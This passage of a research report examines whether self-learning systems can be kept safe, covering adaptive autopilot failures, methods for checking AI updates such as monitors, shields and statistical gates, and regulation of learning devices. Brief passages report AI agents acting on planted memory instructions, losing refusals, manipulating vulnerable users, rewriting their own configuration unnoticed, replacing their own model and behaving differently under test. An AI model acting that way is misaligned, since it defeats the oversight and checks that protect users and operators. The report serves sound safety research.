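| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
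|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | Stable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift |
| 0 | 3 | Unstable after a slow drift |

At a frequency of 16.1, the real system's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction adds to the error and the adaptation amplifies the result. In the first simulation, the system became unstable while its gains were still at values that would have been safe if held fixed.

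Slow drift is worse, because it doesn't depend on an unlucky frequency. Take the last row, where the command is zero and a faulty sensor adds a constant 3 to the measurement. The reference model's output is zero, so the whole measured output y counts as error, and the update law makes K grow at a rate of y². A square is never negative, so K can only rise. For a slowly changing K, the output settles at

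y = 3/(1 + 2K)

which gets smaller as K grows but never reaches zero. K passes 17 after about 800 seconds, and the system becomes unstable. An evaluator who watched for the first ten minutes would have seen the error fall from 1.3 to less than 0.1 and concluded that the controller was learning well.

A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so a sensor error of 0.3 instead of 3 would take about 22 hours to have the same effect.

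In 1983 Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be "serious practical alternatives" to other methods. In the milder journal version (1985), they accepted adaptive control where engineers can guarantee stability in some other way, for example by switching to a known backup controller. In a commentary printed with the journal version, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" and credited the argument with inspiring a lot of work on robustness.

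### Bursting

Drift can also cause a failure called bursting, in which a controller works well for a long time, suddenly begins to oscillate, and then settles down again.

This happens because many combinations of gains work equally well in steady flight, so the data can't show which one is right. Small disturbances slowly shift the gains from one combination to another until they reach an unstable one. The resulting oscillation provides enough information about how the aircraft responds for the controller to find good gains again, and another quiet period begins.

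Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, use bursting as an example of how added complexity creates new risks. They say that designers could not have predicted it, because it happens only when the controller is running a real system. That may have been true of the first designers, but theorists later came to understand bursting. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, derived a limit on the worst-case performance of a wide class of algorithms without informative input, and interpreted several ways of suppressing bursts. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, treats bursting, the MIT rule and Rohrs's example as failures that engineers can now explain and avoid.

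### The repairs and what they cost

One remedy is to add small test movements to the commands so that the data always shows which gains are right, though these movements disturb the aircraft. Rohrs and colleagues also warned in 1985 that this was not a complete solution, because the test signals must be strong enough to outweigh other disturbances and must avoid the high frequencies that cause trouble.

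Other remedies change the update law. One of them, projection, stops the gain at a preset limit. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that this keeps the whole system within bounds for a class of unmodelled dynamics, and demonstrates the result on Rohrs's example. But a controller with this limit can't adapt to damage outside the range its designers planned for. In the simple roll example, a controller limited to k = 5 can save an aircraft whose a has risen to 4, but not one whose a has risen to 6.

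A dead zone turns learning off whenever the error is small. In the example with the faulty sensor, a dead zone of 0.3 halts the drift at K = 4.5, well below the danger point. But the controller never corrects errors smaller than 0.3, and the designers need a good estimate of how large the disturbances will be. If the sensor error were 30 instead of 3, the same dead zone wouldn't stop the drift until K was almost 50, far above the danger point.

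Leakage pulls the gain steadily back towards zero or some trusted value:

k̇ = γex − σk

Drift can no longer build up forever, but the controller also loses gain it needs. With a = 4, γ = 1 and σ = 0.01, the damaged aircraft never completely stops rolling, even with no disturbance and no command from the pilot. It settles at a roll rate of 0.2, because only a lasting error keeps the gain from leaking away.

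All three changes therefore give up the guarantee that the error will shrink to zero, or the ability to adapt to anything, in return for better protection against runaway gains. They also leave open how much unmodelled behaviour a given controller can tolerate. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, describes useful stability margins for adaptive systems as a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for one class of linear systems.

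### Later aircraft and a second look at the X-15

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked how a modern adaptive controller would have handled the 1967 flight. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off course, spun and went into a limit cycle, much as the real one had.

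They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on a Lyapunov proof, which adds adaptation to a conventional controller. When the control surfaces reach the limits of their movement, the new controller calculates how much of the error comes from those limits and doesn't learn from that part. In the simulation, the aircraft recovered and completed its flight.

The simulation shows that the 1967 failure wasn't an unavoidable result of adaptation. But one simulated accident can't support Dydek and colleagues' further claim that a modern controller would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights safely. The 80% loss was their assumption about the effect of the electrical fault, a simple control program stood in for the pilot, and the simulation didn't reproduce every event.

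Simulations in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) support the same point. A non-adaptive controller and a standard adaptive one both performed unacceptably on a hypersonic vehicle that is unstable without control. An adaptive controller that accounted for the limits of the control surfaces followed its commands.

NASA has also tested adaptive controllers in real aircraft with simulated damage. On an F-15 with one tail surface locked in place, adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to control it. NASA later flew adaptive controllers of varying complexity on an F/A-18 with simulated failures.

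*L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes tests of a smaller, remotely piloted aircraft in the Learn-to-Fly programme that allow a comparison between an adaptive controller and a human pilot. Engineers used the wing flaps to make the aircraft less stable in roll, and added test movements to give the controller informative data. The controller made large errors at first, but quickly learned how the altered aircraft behaved and then navigated as expected. The human pilot also kept the aircraft in the air, but found it difficult to fly and had large oscillations on the first attempt. The engineers had wanted to make the aircraft unstable but managed only to remove its natural stability, so the test was easier than planned.

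NASA evidently didn't abandon adaptive control after the 1967 accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, its large Moon rocket, that uses ideas from the X-15.

### What this means for the three positions

Rohrs's example is unusually clear evidence that learning can create hazards of its own. When two controllers run the same system with the same faulty sensor, the one with its gain fixed at 1 stays stable indefinitely, while the one that learns eventually fails. An assessor who could measure the exact risk at every moment, but not intervene, would see it rise only in the learning system. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that learning systems are only harder to assess.

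The later history supports the view that better methods can close much of the safety gap between self-learning and static systems. Engineers worked out why adaptive controllers failed and found fixes that they could prove would work under stated conditions. This took decades, even though these controllers adjust only a handful of numbers. Fixed controllers also failed in some of the same research, when the aircraft changed too much for their settings.

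Language models have no comparable equations. An adaptive autopilot has a reference model, so engineers can calculate its error at every instant. Nobody can write down how an ideal assistant would respond to every request, and the usual substitute is people's approval, which can be wrong. There is also no known function like V that measures how far a language model is from safe behaviour and provably never rises as the model learns. The repairs carry over to language models only as ideas. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare changes to the update law with regularization, the machine-learning practice of penalizing large or unnecessary changes. The penalty that kept small models refusing harmful requests during self-training works a little like leakage towards a trusted value, but the evidence for it comes from experiments, not from a stability proof.

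The explanation of drift may be the most useful lesson for self-learning AI. An autopilot's gains drift when steady flight gives it no information about them. An agent that does only harmless jobs gets no information about when to refuse, and in several experiments its refusals weakened. Adding refusals to its memory helped, much as test movements help an autopilot. But during bursting, an autopilot begins to oscillate, and the oscillation supplies the data that corrects it. When an agent wrongly agrees to a harmful request, the person who asked may be pleased, and that response teaches the agent to agree again.

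## Methods for checking a system while it learns

Engineers could prove that some adaptive autopilots were stable because they had equations for the aircraft. Most other learning systems have no such equations, so researchers have developed different ways to check them. These methods are a good test of the view that self-learning systems look unsafe mainly because the tools for examining them are underdeveloped. Researchers now have quite a few tools, some with mathematical guarantees, but these mostly cover small models or average performance.

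### Limits on how far an update can go

A system's behaviour can change even when its weights stay close to their tested values. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate which changes are harmless for a particular model. Software searches for upper and lower limits around each weight's current value, such that every model within those limits passes a chosen test.

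Suppose a filter has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and blocks a certain message if 2w₁ − w₂ is above zero. Both weights are 1, so the score is 1. If training can move each weight by at most a, the lowest possible score is

2(1 − a) − (1 + a) = 1 − 3a

After each training step, the software moves any weight outside the box back to the nearest limit. The filter therefore keeps blocking the message as long as a is below one third, whatever data it learns from.

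Larger networks need the same arithmetic layer by layer. The calculation is fast, but it allows for every weight taking its worst value at once, so it becomes more pessimistic with each layer. In a deep network, the limits on the early layers may be so tight that those layers can hardly learn.

The guarantee doesn't weaken as updates accumulate, because the limits stay fixed around the tested version. It is still subject to sampling error. With N test examples and 95% confidence, evaluators have to allow for an error of

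√(ln 20 / 2N)

or 2.2 percentage points for 3,000 examples. If even the worst model in the box makes no mistakes on the test, the 3/n rule gives a tighter figure of 0.1 points. Either way, ruling out failures that happen once in a million requests would take millions of examples.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers, and on hate-speech and sentiment classifiers built on language models from companies such as OpenAI. The updated text classifiers kept a guaranteed minimum accuracy on their original data, though this sometimes slightly reduced their accuracy on the new data. But the method updated only a single layer on top of the language models, which stayed frozen.

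*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extended the idea to agents that learn from rewards. Engineers list every situation in which some action could lead to harm, and software finds a box within which the agent's preferred action is safe in every listed situation. In tests on simple grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice, agents confined to the box stayed safe on their original task while they learned a new one.

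Agents trained with elastic weight consolidation, an older method that penalizes changes to important weights without limiting them, could forget how to stay safe. If moving a weight by d adds a penalty of ½cd² and improves the new task's objective by gd, training settles at d = g/c. A large enough g can therefore move the weight any distance, whereas a box keeps it within fixed limits.

The *SafeAdapt* guarantee covers only the original task and holds only if the agent always takes its preferred action. Language models usually choose among likely words at random, and nobody can list every dangerous situation for a general-purpose assistant.

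One attempt did involve changing a language model, though an old and small one. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, used GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and allowed changes to 147,456 extra numbers added to it. If the system is a distance m from breaking a safety limit, and its behaviour can change by at most L for each unit of change in those numbers, then any change smaller than

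r = m/L

is safe. A gate based on this rule accepted 35.2% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones. However, the guarantee relied on an estimate of L. With a proven value, the method worked for no more than 17,408 numbers.

### Monitors, shields and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks what a system does, so engineers can use it without knowing how the system has changed. A shield goes further and replaces a dangerous action with a safe one. If engineers can prove that the shield always works, the rest of the system can learn freely.

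Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use automatic emergency braking to show what such a proof would involve. Engineers define a set of situations they know to be safe, then prove that braking never takes the car outside it. But Rueß and Burton doubt that conventional safety engineering suits AI systems, because it relies on a person who can take over, on behaviour that engineers can test, and on a complete description of the operating conditions. An emergency brake, for example, has to act before any driver could take over. A chatbot can usually fall back on declining a request, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in disorder.

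Shields can also hide a decline in the system behind them, as Anisimov and colleagues point out. Suppose a shield catches 90% of harmful actions, and learning raises the rate at which the system attempts them from 1 in 1,000 actions to 1 in 100. The rate at which harmful actions get through would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which users might not notice for some time. Operators would learn of the problem much sooner if they counted how many actions the shield caught.

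US Navy engineers have tested a monitor on a system that keeps learning. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes the design, which is eventually meant for tracking on aircraft carrier decks. The system has several image classifiers, each with an active and a reserve set of weights. The active set keeps learning, while the reserve set changes only when a new version passes its tests and, if the operators require it, a person approves. The monitor can alert people, start retraining or shut the system down.

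The engineers tested the design on images of handwritten digits that gradually rotated. A classifier trained on digits tilted by up to 10 degrees scored 100% on digits tilted by 10 to 20 degrees, but 22% on digits tilted by 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining kept the system accurate for longer when the images changed slowly, but made little difference when they changed quickly.

The monitor couldn't measure accuracy directly, because images that arrive during use have no labels. It used substitutes, such as the classifiers' confidence and how closely an image resembled their training data. These tracked accuracy, and the monitor raised an alarm when confidence fell too low. But a system that learns to make errors with high confidence would pass this kind of check. Goodman and colleagues repeated the retraining trials only three times and left for later work the part of the design that certifies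 future behaviour.

*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025) suggests two methods that might still work on a language model that keeps changing. One is a classifier that checks outputs during use. The other is metamorphic testing, where testers change something that shouldn't matter and check that the behaviour stays the same. Testers don't need to know the right answer, only that the two answers should match. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws by day and by night, even after the laws change.

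Chan noted that nobody had yet applied either method to continual learning, and doubted that they would be enough. Das and colleagues have since tried a reasoning monitor on learning assistants, and the monitor missed many of the failures caused by faulty tools.

### Statistical approval of each update

Another approach is to demand evidence for each update, much as regulators do for a new drug. In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues developed a version for systems that learn from rewards, called high-confidence policy improvement. The algorithm uses part of the data to choose an update and keeps the rest for testing it. If X is the difference between the new and old scores on one trial, and always lies between −1 and 1, then n trials with an average difference X̄ give a cautious estimate of the improvement:

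X̄ − √(2 ln(1/α) / n)

This estimate is too high with probability at most α. With 1,000 trials and α at 5%, the second term is 0.077, so the new version must score at least 7.7 points better on average before the algorithm can approve it.

Thomas and colleagues later generalized this into Seldonian algorithms, in which users choose the requirement, such as a limit on a harmful side effect. If the data doesn't support any update, the algorithm returns "no solution found" and the old version stays in place.

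One test at 5% is fairly reliable, but a long series of them isn't. Suppose a developer proposes 50 updates, all unacceptable, and tests each independently at 5%. The chance of at least one wrong approval is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

To keep the total risk at 5%, the developer can spend it a little at a time. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one such schedule, in which update i gets an allowance of

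αᵢ = 0.05 × 6/(π²i²)

The sum of 1/i² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, so the allowances never add up to more than 5%, however long the series continues. But later updates face much stricter tests. The table compares these tests with a single 5% test that has an 80% chance of approving a real improvement of a given size.

| Update | Allowance | Data needed to keep the 80% chance | Chance of approval with no extra data |
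|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 1.2 times as much | 73% |
| 10th | 0.03% | 3 times as much | 17% |
| 50th | 0.001% | 4 times as much | 4% |

The data requirement grows slowly, so a developer who updates monthly could probably meet it. More frequent updates make this harder because they leave less time to collect new data.

Wu and colleagues tested a similar schedule on software that adjusts its own settings for a numerical calculation. When a quick screening was enough for approval, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that didn't help. With the statistical gate, none did, and final performance was slightly better. However, the gate needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each update separately at 5% also produced no errors and needed fewer evaluations, so the shared budget had no benefit in this case.

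In some artificial trials, the budget reduced errors from about 4% of runs to 0.2%. But almost all the errors it prevented were updates with no effect, and it also blocked useful updates, so performance was lower.

They also ran the gate on two updates to an image classifier. The first improved accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.43 points higher during development but showed no measurable benefit on fresh images. It corrected 401 of the old version's errors but made 405 new ones, so the gate kept the old version.

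### Bio-creep

A series of updates can also make a system worse even when every test gives the right answer. The same can happen with drugs. Regulators often approve a new drug if it is "non-inferior", meaning not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If they compare each new drug only with the latest one, quality can fall a little with each approval, which researchers call bio-creep.

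In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined whether the same could happen with medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting manufacturers release some updates without a new review each time, an idea that led to predetermined change control plans.

One simulation tracked a diagnostic model's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. A simulated manufacturer alternated between two kinds of update. One lowered sensitivity by 2.5 points and raised specificity by 1.25, and the other did the reverse. Either update was acceptable alone, but together they lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

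The table shows sensitivity at the end of this simulation and two others.

| Proposed updates | Never update | Compare with the last approved version | Compare with every approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse overall each time | 78.8% | 71.5% | 77.8% |
| Retrained on more and more data | 57.4% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Better or worse depending on when they are tested | 77.3% | Not reported | 63.3% |

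Comparing each update with every approved version and limiting wrong approvals over a recent period almost eliminated bio-creep, while still letting helpful updates through (second row).

The last row shows a more worrying result. When the models' relative quality kept shifting over time, the approval rule did worse than never updating, because bad updates looked good when tested. The final figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, since sensitivity averaged over the whole simulation was 68.7% with the rule and 71.2% without updates. But changing conditions are the main reason to update a medical model, so the safeguard works least well in the situation where people most need it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise warns that these safeguards control errors only if the data keeps coming from the same source, and calls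 for methods that don't need this assumption.

Feng and colleagues don't think an automatic rule can control errors forever without blocking many good updates. They suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Agents that help produce their own evidence

Approving an update to a self-evolving agent is harder still, because the agent may produce the data and even the tests that people use to judge it. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that most statistical guarantees assume that the data and tests come from outside the agent. If they don't, the guarantee no longer applies, though this doesn't prove that the agent will fail. Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee could be restored.

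Sengupta's design keeps the language model frozen and limits changes to a small steering component and the surrounding instructions, tools and memory. Each change must pass a statistical gate, and the software records every decision. In tests on 52 real software bugs, the full design raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These were single runs that measured usefulness, not safety. Sengupta left the gate for changes to instructions and tools out of the live tests because it took too long, so the results don't show whether it works.

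Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address a related problem, in which an agent fixes the tasks it fails but gets worse at those it used to complete. Let Z be the share of tasks that the agent fails, G the gain in overall score from improving on those tasks, and D the average change in score on the others. In the worst case, every change on the others is a loss, so the overall improvement is at least

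G − (1 − Z)D

If an agent fails 20% of its tasks, gains 6 points from fixing some of them, and changes by 5 points on the rest, it improves by at least 6 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 points. Cai and colleagues propose approving an update only if this minimum is still positive after allowing for measurement error.

This rule stops working once an agent is good enough. If the allowed change is 5 points and measurement error takes up another 2, an agent that succeeds on 94% of tasks has a ceiling of

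1 − 0.94 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 93.3%

The agent is already above the ceiling, so the rule can't approve further improvements, even real ones. Developers can raise the ceiling by measuring an update's actual losses, but smaller gains can take more testing to confirm. This is awkward for safety, where developers may want to go from 99% to 99.9%.

Scrivens argues that any gate that sorts updates into safe and unsafe from imperfect evidence has a similar problem. Suppose a system proposes a million updates and the gate may accept only one unsafe update on average. If the evidence for safe and unsafe updates forms two bell curves one standard deviation apart, even the best gate accepts at most 87 safe updates in a million. A method that accepts only updates it can prove safe, and can prove half of the safe ones, accepts 500,000. In three systems that Scrivens measured, the curves were less than a tenth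 of a standard deviation apart, so even the best gate would accept only one or two safe updates in a million.

These figures are for a fixed quality of evidence, but more testing moves the two curves further apart. Wu and colleagues derive a similar limit and note that it may not apply if the amount of evidence per update can grow. The argument therefore shows that safe self-improvement through testing alone takes increasing resources, but not that it is impossible.

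### Live comparison and rollback

Developers can also release an update to some users, compare it with the old version, and restore the old one if something goes wrong. GitHub and Cursor run comparisons like this. Cai and colleagues mention several 2026 systems that do something similar for self-evolving agents. MOSS tests a change on earlier failures, asks the user to approve it, and can restore the previous version if the new one fails basic checks. HarnessX also checks whether the agent can still do tasks it solved before.

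How much a live comparison can detect depends on traffic. Suppose an update doubles the rate of harmful responses from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the comparison needs about 18,500 requests for each version. If the rate doubles from one in a million to two in a million, it needs 18.5 million for each. Cursor Tab handles that many in a little over two hours, but a hospital never will. The comparison also needs a person or an automated check to recognize the harmful responses.

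Rollback restores an earlier version of the system, but it can't retrieve an email that an agent has sent or a file that it has leaked. It also discards whatever the system has learned since that version, which gives operators a reason to hesitate. Deleting one bad note from an agent's memory may not be enough. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents that acted on a planted instruction often wrote new notes that repeated it, so operators would need a complete copy of the memory from before the attack.

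### Repeated safety training and replay

Another option is to keep reminding the system of what it has learned. In replay, developers mix old examples into the new training, so that each step reduces the combined error

new-task error + λ × old-task error

where λ sets how much the old examples count. For a language model, these could be harmful requests paired with refusals. Training then has a reason to preserve refusals, which is missing when a model practises only coding.

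Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that replay also made their certified boxes more useful. They stored between 1,000 and 15,000 old images. In the hardest of three settings, with the largest store, their classifier did better than a standard replay method that has no guarantee. In the easiest setting, the classifier could already learn the new tasks without replay, so replay could add little.

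Replay protects only what the examples cover, and this limit matters more for language models than for digit recognition. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into training on user feedback, their model did better on safety tests but still manipulated vulnerable users. Repairing the damage afterwards is also unreliable. A short round of safety training barely improved the self-trained coding model that Shao and colleagues tested. Chan adds that the full alignment training for a large model is too expensive to repeat after every update, and presents replay of a model's core values as an open question.

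*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes making safety training a permanent process in which simulated attacks continually test the system and the results feed back into training. The paper argues by induction that a system that starts out safe will stay safe forever if each update keeps it safe. When a serious new risk appears, people would halt the system and rebuild it from a verified checkpoint.

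The induction guarantees safety only if every update is certain to keep the system safe. If each update has a 99.9% chance of doing so, a system that updates daily has only a 69% chance of staying safe for a year. The paper is a proposal, and whether its plan works depends on how reliable each step is in practice.

### Whether internal safeguards survive

Researchers can sometimes find the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. They could then check those parts after every update, which might reveal damage before any refusal fails. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* is the closest example. It used a penalty to hold a small group of refusal features steady while three small models trained themselves. Researchers could use the same measurement as a warning, without the penalty, by running a fixed set of harmful requests through the old and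 new versions and comparing the activity of those features.

An intact safeguard doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, however. SE-Agent's weights never changed, so it kept every internal mechanism that safety training had produced, but it refused far fewer harmful requests when it read its own notes. Researchers would have to run the check with the agent's memory loaded. They would also need to know which features to look for, because an assistant that shares a private document with the wrong person may not be using its refusal features.

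### Reading what an agent has written down

Learning that is stored as text is the easiest kind to inspect. A person or a second model can read each new note, delete the bad ones and keep a dated record of every change. Developers can also move some learning from weights into text, for instance by having one model rewrite another's instructions based on the other model's past scores. People can then read what the system has learned, although changing the weights can still produce better performance.

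Reading an agent's notes catches some problems much better than others. A reviewer would probably question an instruction to send all invoices to an unfamiliar address, or a rule for "all future" tasks that overrides an earlier safety rule. But even a careful reader would have approved the household tips that led an agent to pour water on an alarm clock. A better check is to load the notes and test the agent on a fixed set of harmful requests, which takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to guess what a note will do.

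Someone also has to read the changes a system makes to itself. Nobody noticed for two weeks that an OpenClaw agent kept rewriting its own configuration file, even though the changes were in plain text.

### What carries over to language models

Output classifiers, live comparisons, rollback and reviews of text memory work with models of any size because they don't require understanding the weights. Statistical approval works with large models where people can score the results reliably, as with code that passes or fails its tests. Certified limits on weights aren't yet useful for large models, since the largest tests of them used GPT-2 or a single layer on top of a frozen model.

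All these methods also need protection from the system they check. Wu and colleagues assume that an update can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining error budget. This protection depends on ordinary computer security, which can fail. For example, Irregular's maintenance agent could replace the model it ran on because its operators had given it the necessary access.

Even secure checks leave gaps. The statistical gates control average performance, so they can pass an update that helps with most requests but causes a rare disaster. None of the methods can guarantee good behaviour in situations that nobody thought to test, or from a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. These gaps also exist for frozen systems, and they come from a shortage of evidence as much as from immature methods.

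No method here establishes whether learning has changed an agent's goals or made it less responsive to correction than it was on release. Evaluators should be able to measure responsiveness by giving a copy of the agent a standard set of corrections after each update and recording how much its behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues did something similar with two small models, but neither had been modifying itself, and nobody has published the same test on an agent after months of real work.

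## How regulators treat systems that keep learning

Most safety regulators approve one version of a product and expect the manufacturer to keep selling that version. A system that changes itself would no longer be the approved version, so regulators in medicine, aviation and road transport mostly approve systems that stay fixed between reviewed updates. Regulators may be cautious because learning systems are more dangerous, or only because they have no good way to approve such systems. The reasons they give help show which.

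### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a significant change, which is slow for software it could retrain every month.

The FDA warned in a 2019 discussion paper that, after release, an adaptive algorithm may respond to the same input differently than it did when the agency cleared it. The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes and the agency approves them along with the device. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gave detailed advice on them, and the current version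 dates from August 2025.

Suppose a company sells software that warns of sepsis. Its plan starts with a list of specific changes, such as retraining on new patients to catch more cases, or accepting readings from another brand of monitor. The company states how often it expects to make changes, whether a person or software will make them, and whether every hospital will get the same change or each will get its own. The FDA recommends a short list that includes only changes the company can test.

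The second part of the plan is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing it. The company has to set the pass mark in advance. The test data should be new to the model and generally come from hospitals that didn't supply the training data. The third part weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make any listed change without applying again, as long as the change passes the tests. It has to document each change and should tell users what is different. If a retrained model fails its tests, the company can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seize it. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

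The law also includes a partial defence against bio-creep, the gradual loss of quality over a series of approved updates. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If that device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare its product with the version from before those changes. The defence is partial because a changed version can serve as the comparison once the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

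*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a plan in use. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developers retrained the model, and the new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. They also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. This is gated updating because the model stayed locked between versions.

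### Automatic updates and the low use of plans

The FDA's advice also covers what it calls continuous learning, where software makes the changes automatically. The agency says it will consider such plans but that they have "an additional degree of complexity". It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what automatic updates can do and discuss their plans with the agency before applying.

Even so, there is little sign of it on the market. When the FDA issued its advice in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on sale were locked. In October 2026, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues still described marketed devices as "generally locked" in *AEGIS*, without naming an exception. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized AI devices 1,614 times, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

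Few AI devices have an authorized plan for changes of any kind. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 2023 and 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had an authorized plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The two studies evidently used different samples and may have counted plans differently.

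Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified yet. One likely barrier is that a plan can cover only changes the manufacturer foresees. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that developers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee future changes. The problem is worse for continuous learning, which is most useful when it responds to something nobody predicted. A manufacturer might also worry that software could update itself outside the plan and put the company in breach before anyone noticed.

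### The case against relying on locked algorithms

Babic and colleagues objected to the FDA's 2019 proposal within months, in the *Science* article that called for continuous monitoring. In Technology Networks' *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they warn that small, unnoticed changes to a model or new types of data can cause serious mistakes. Locking a model prevents only the unnoticed changes.

*What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (2021) argues that locked algorithms are "not per se safer" and could do more harm than adaptive ones if their training data is out of date. But it accepts that locked algorithms are easier to evaluate, because they are more like the technologies assessors already know. A regulator can therefore have a good reason to prefer a locked device without believing it is less risky.

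In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke et al., 2020), some of the same researchers later argued that regulators should assess the whole system of care around a device, including the people who use it. On this view, testing the new model isn't enough, because a sepsis alert, for example, might become more accurate but go off more often, and nurses might start to ignore it. Gerke and colleagues still welcome adaptive algorithms, since much of the value of medical AI comes from its ability to update, but their approach would make each update harder to review.

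Change control plans answer only part of the objection from Babic and colleagues. They cover changes that a manufacturer makes, but a locked model can also become less accurate because the patient population has changed. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has also told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to monitor them. The monitoring that Babic and colleagues wanted in 2019 is still mostly under discussion.

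Afdideh and colleagues have built a tool that could do some of this work. It decides whether to approve each retrained model and separately checks the one already in use. In a test with sepsis data, the first model caught 72.3% of cases and a later one caught 70.2%. The later model was above the tool's 66% minimum, but the tool sent it for clinical review because it was more than 1.5 percentage points below the first. Comparing every version with a fixed reference also guards against bio-creep.

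The tool also detected when patients came from a different hospital. With batches of at least 500 patients, it did so every time, and it raised no false alarms on patients from the original hospital. But it checks only for changes in the input data, so it would miss a change in how symptoms relate to outcomes, another risk that Babic and colleagues listed. Afdideh and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and chose the thresholds for illustration.

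### Aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators also separate systems by when they learn, as the FAA does with its categories of "learned" and "learning" AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that learn offline and are frozen when the agency approves them, so an aircraft manufacturer can't use that guidance to show that a system that learns in flight is safe. Excluding online learning from the guidance doesn't mean that EASA found it dangerous.

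Many countries regulate cars through type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle type and the manufacturer must build every car to match it. A body hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes the shared rules, including Regulation No. 156 on software updates, in force since 2021. Manufacturers must track the software on their vehicles and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, they must go back to the authority.

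Cars that retrained their own driving software every night would be hard to fit into this system, because each would soon differ from the approved type and from every other car. Manufacturers can still collect data from cars they have sold, retrain a model centrally and send out an approved update. The rule therefore favours gated updating, for much the same reason as the FDA's does.

### The EU AI Act

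The EU AI Act deals with learning more directly. Its strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants and AI in many medical devices. Before selling one, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements.

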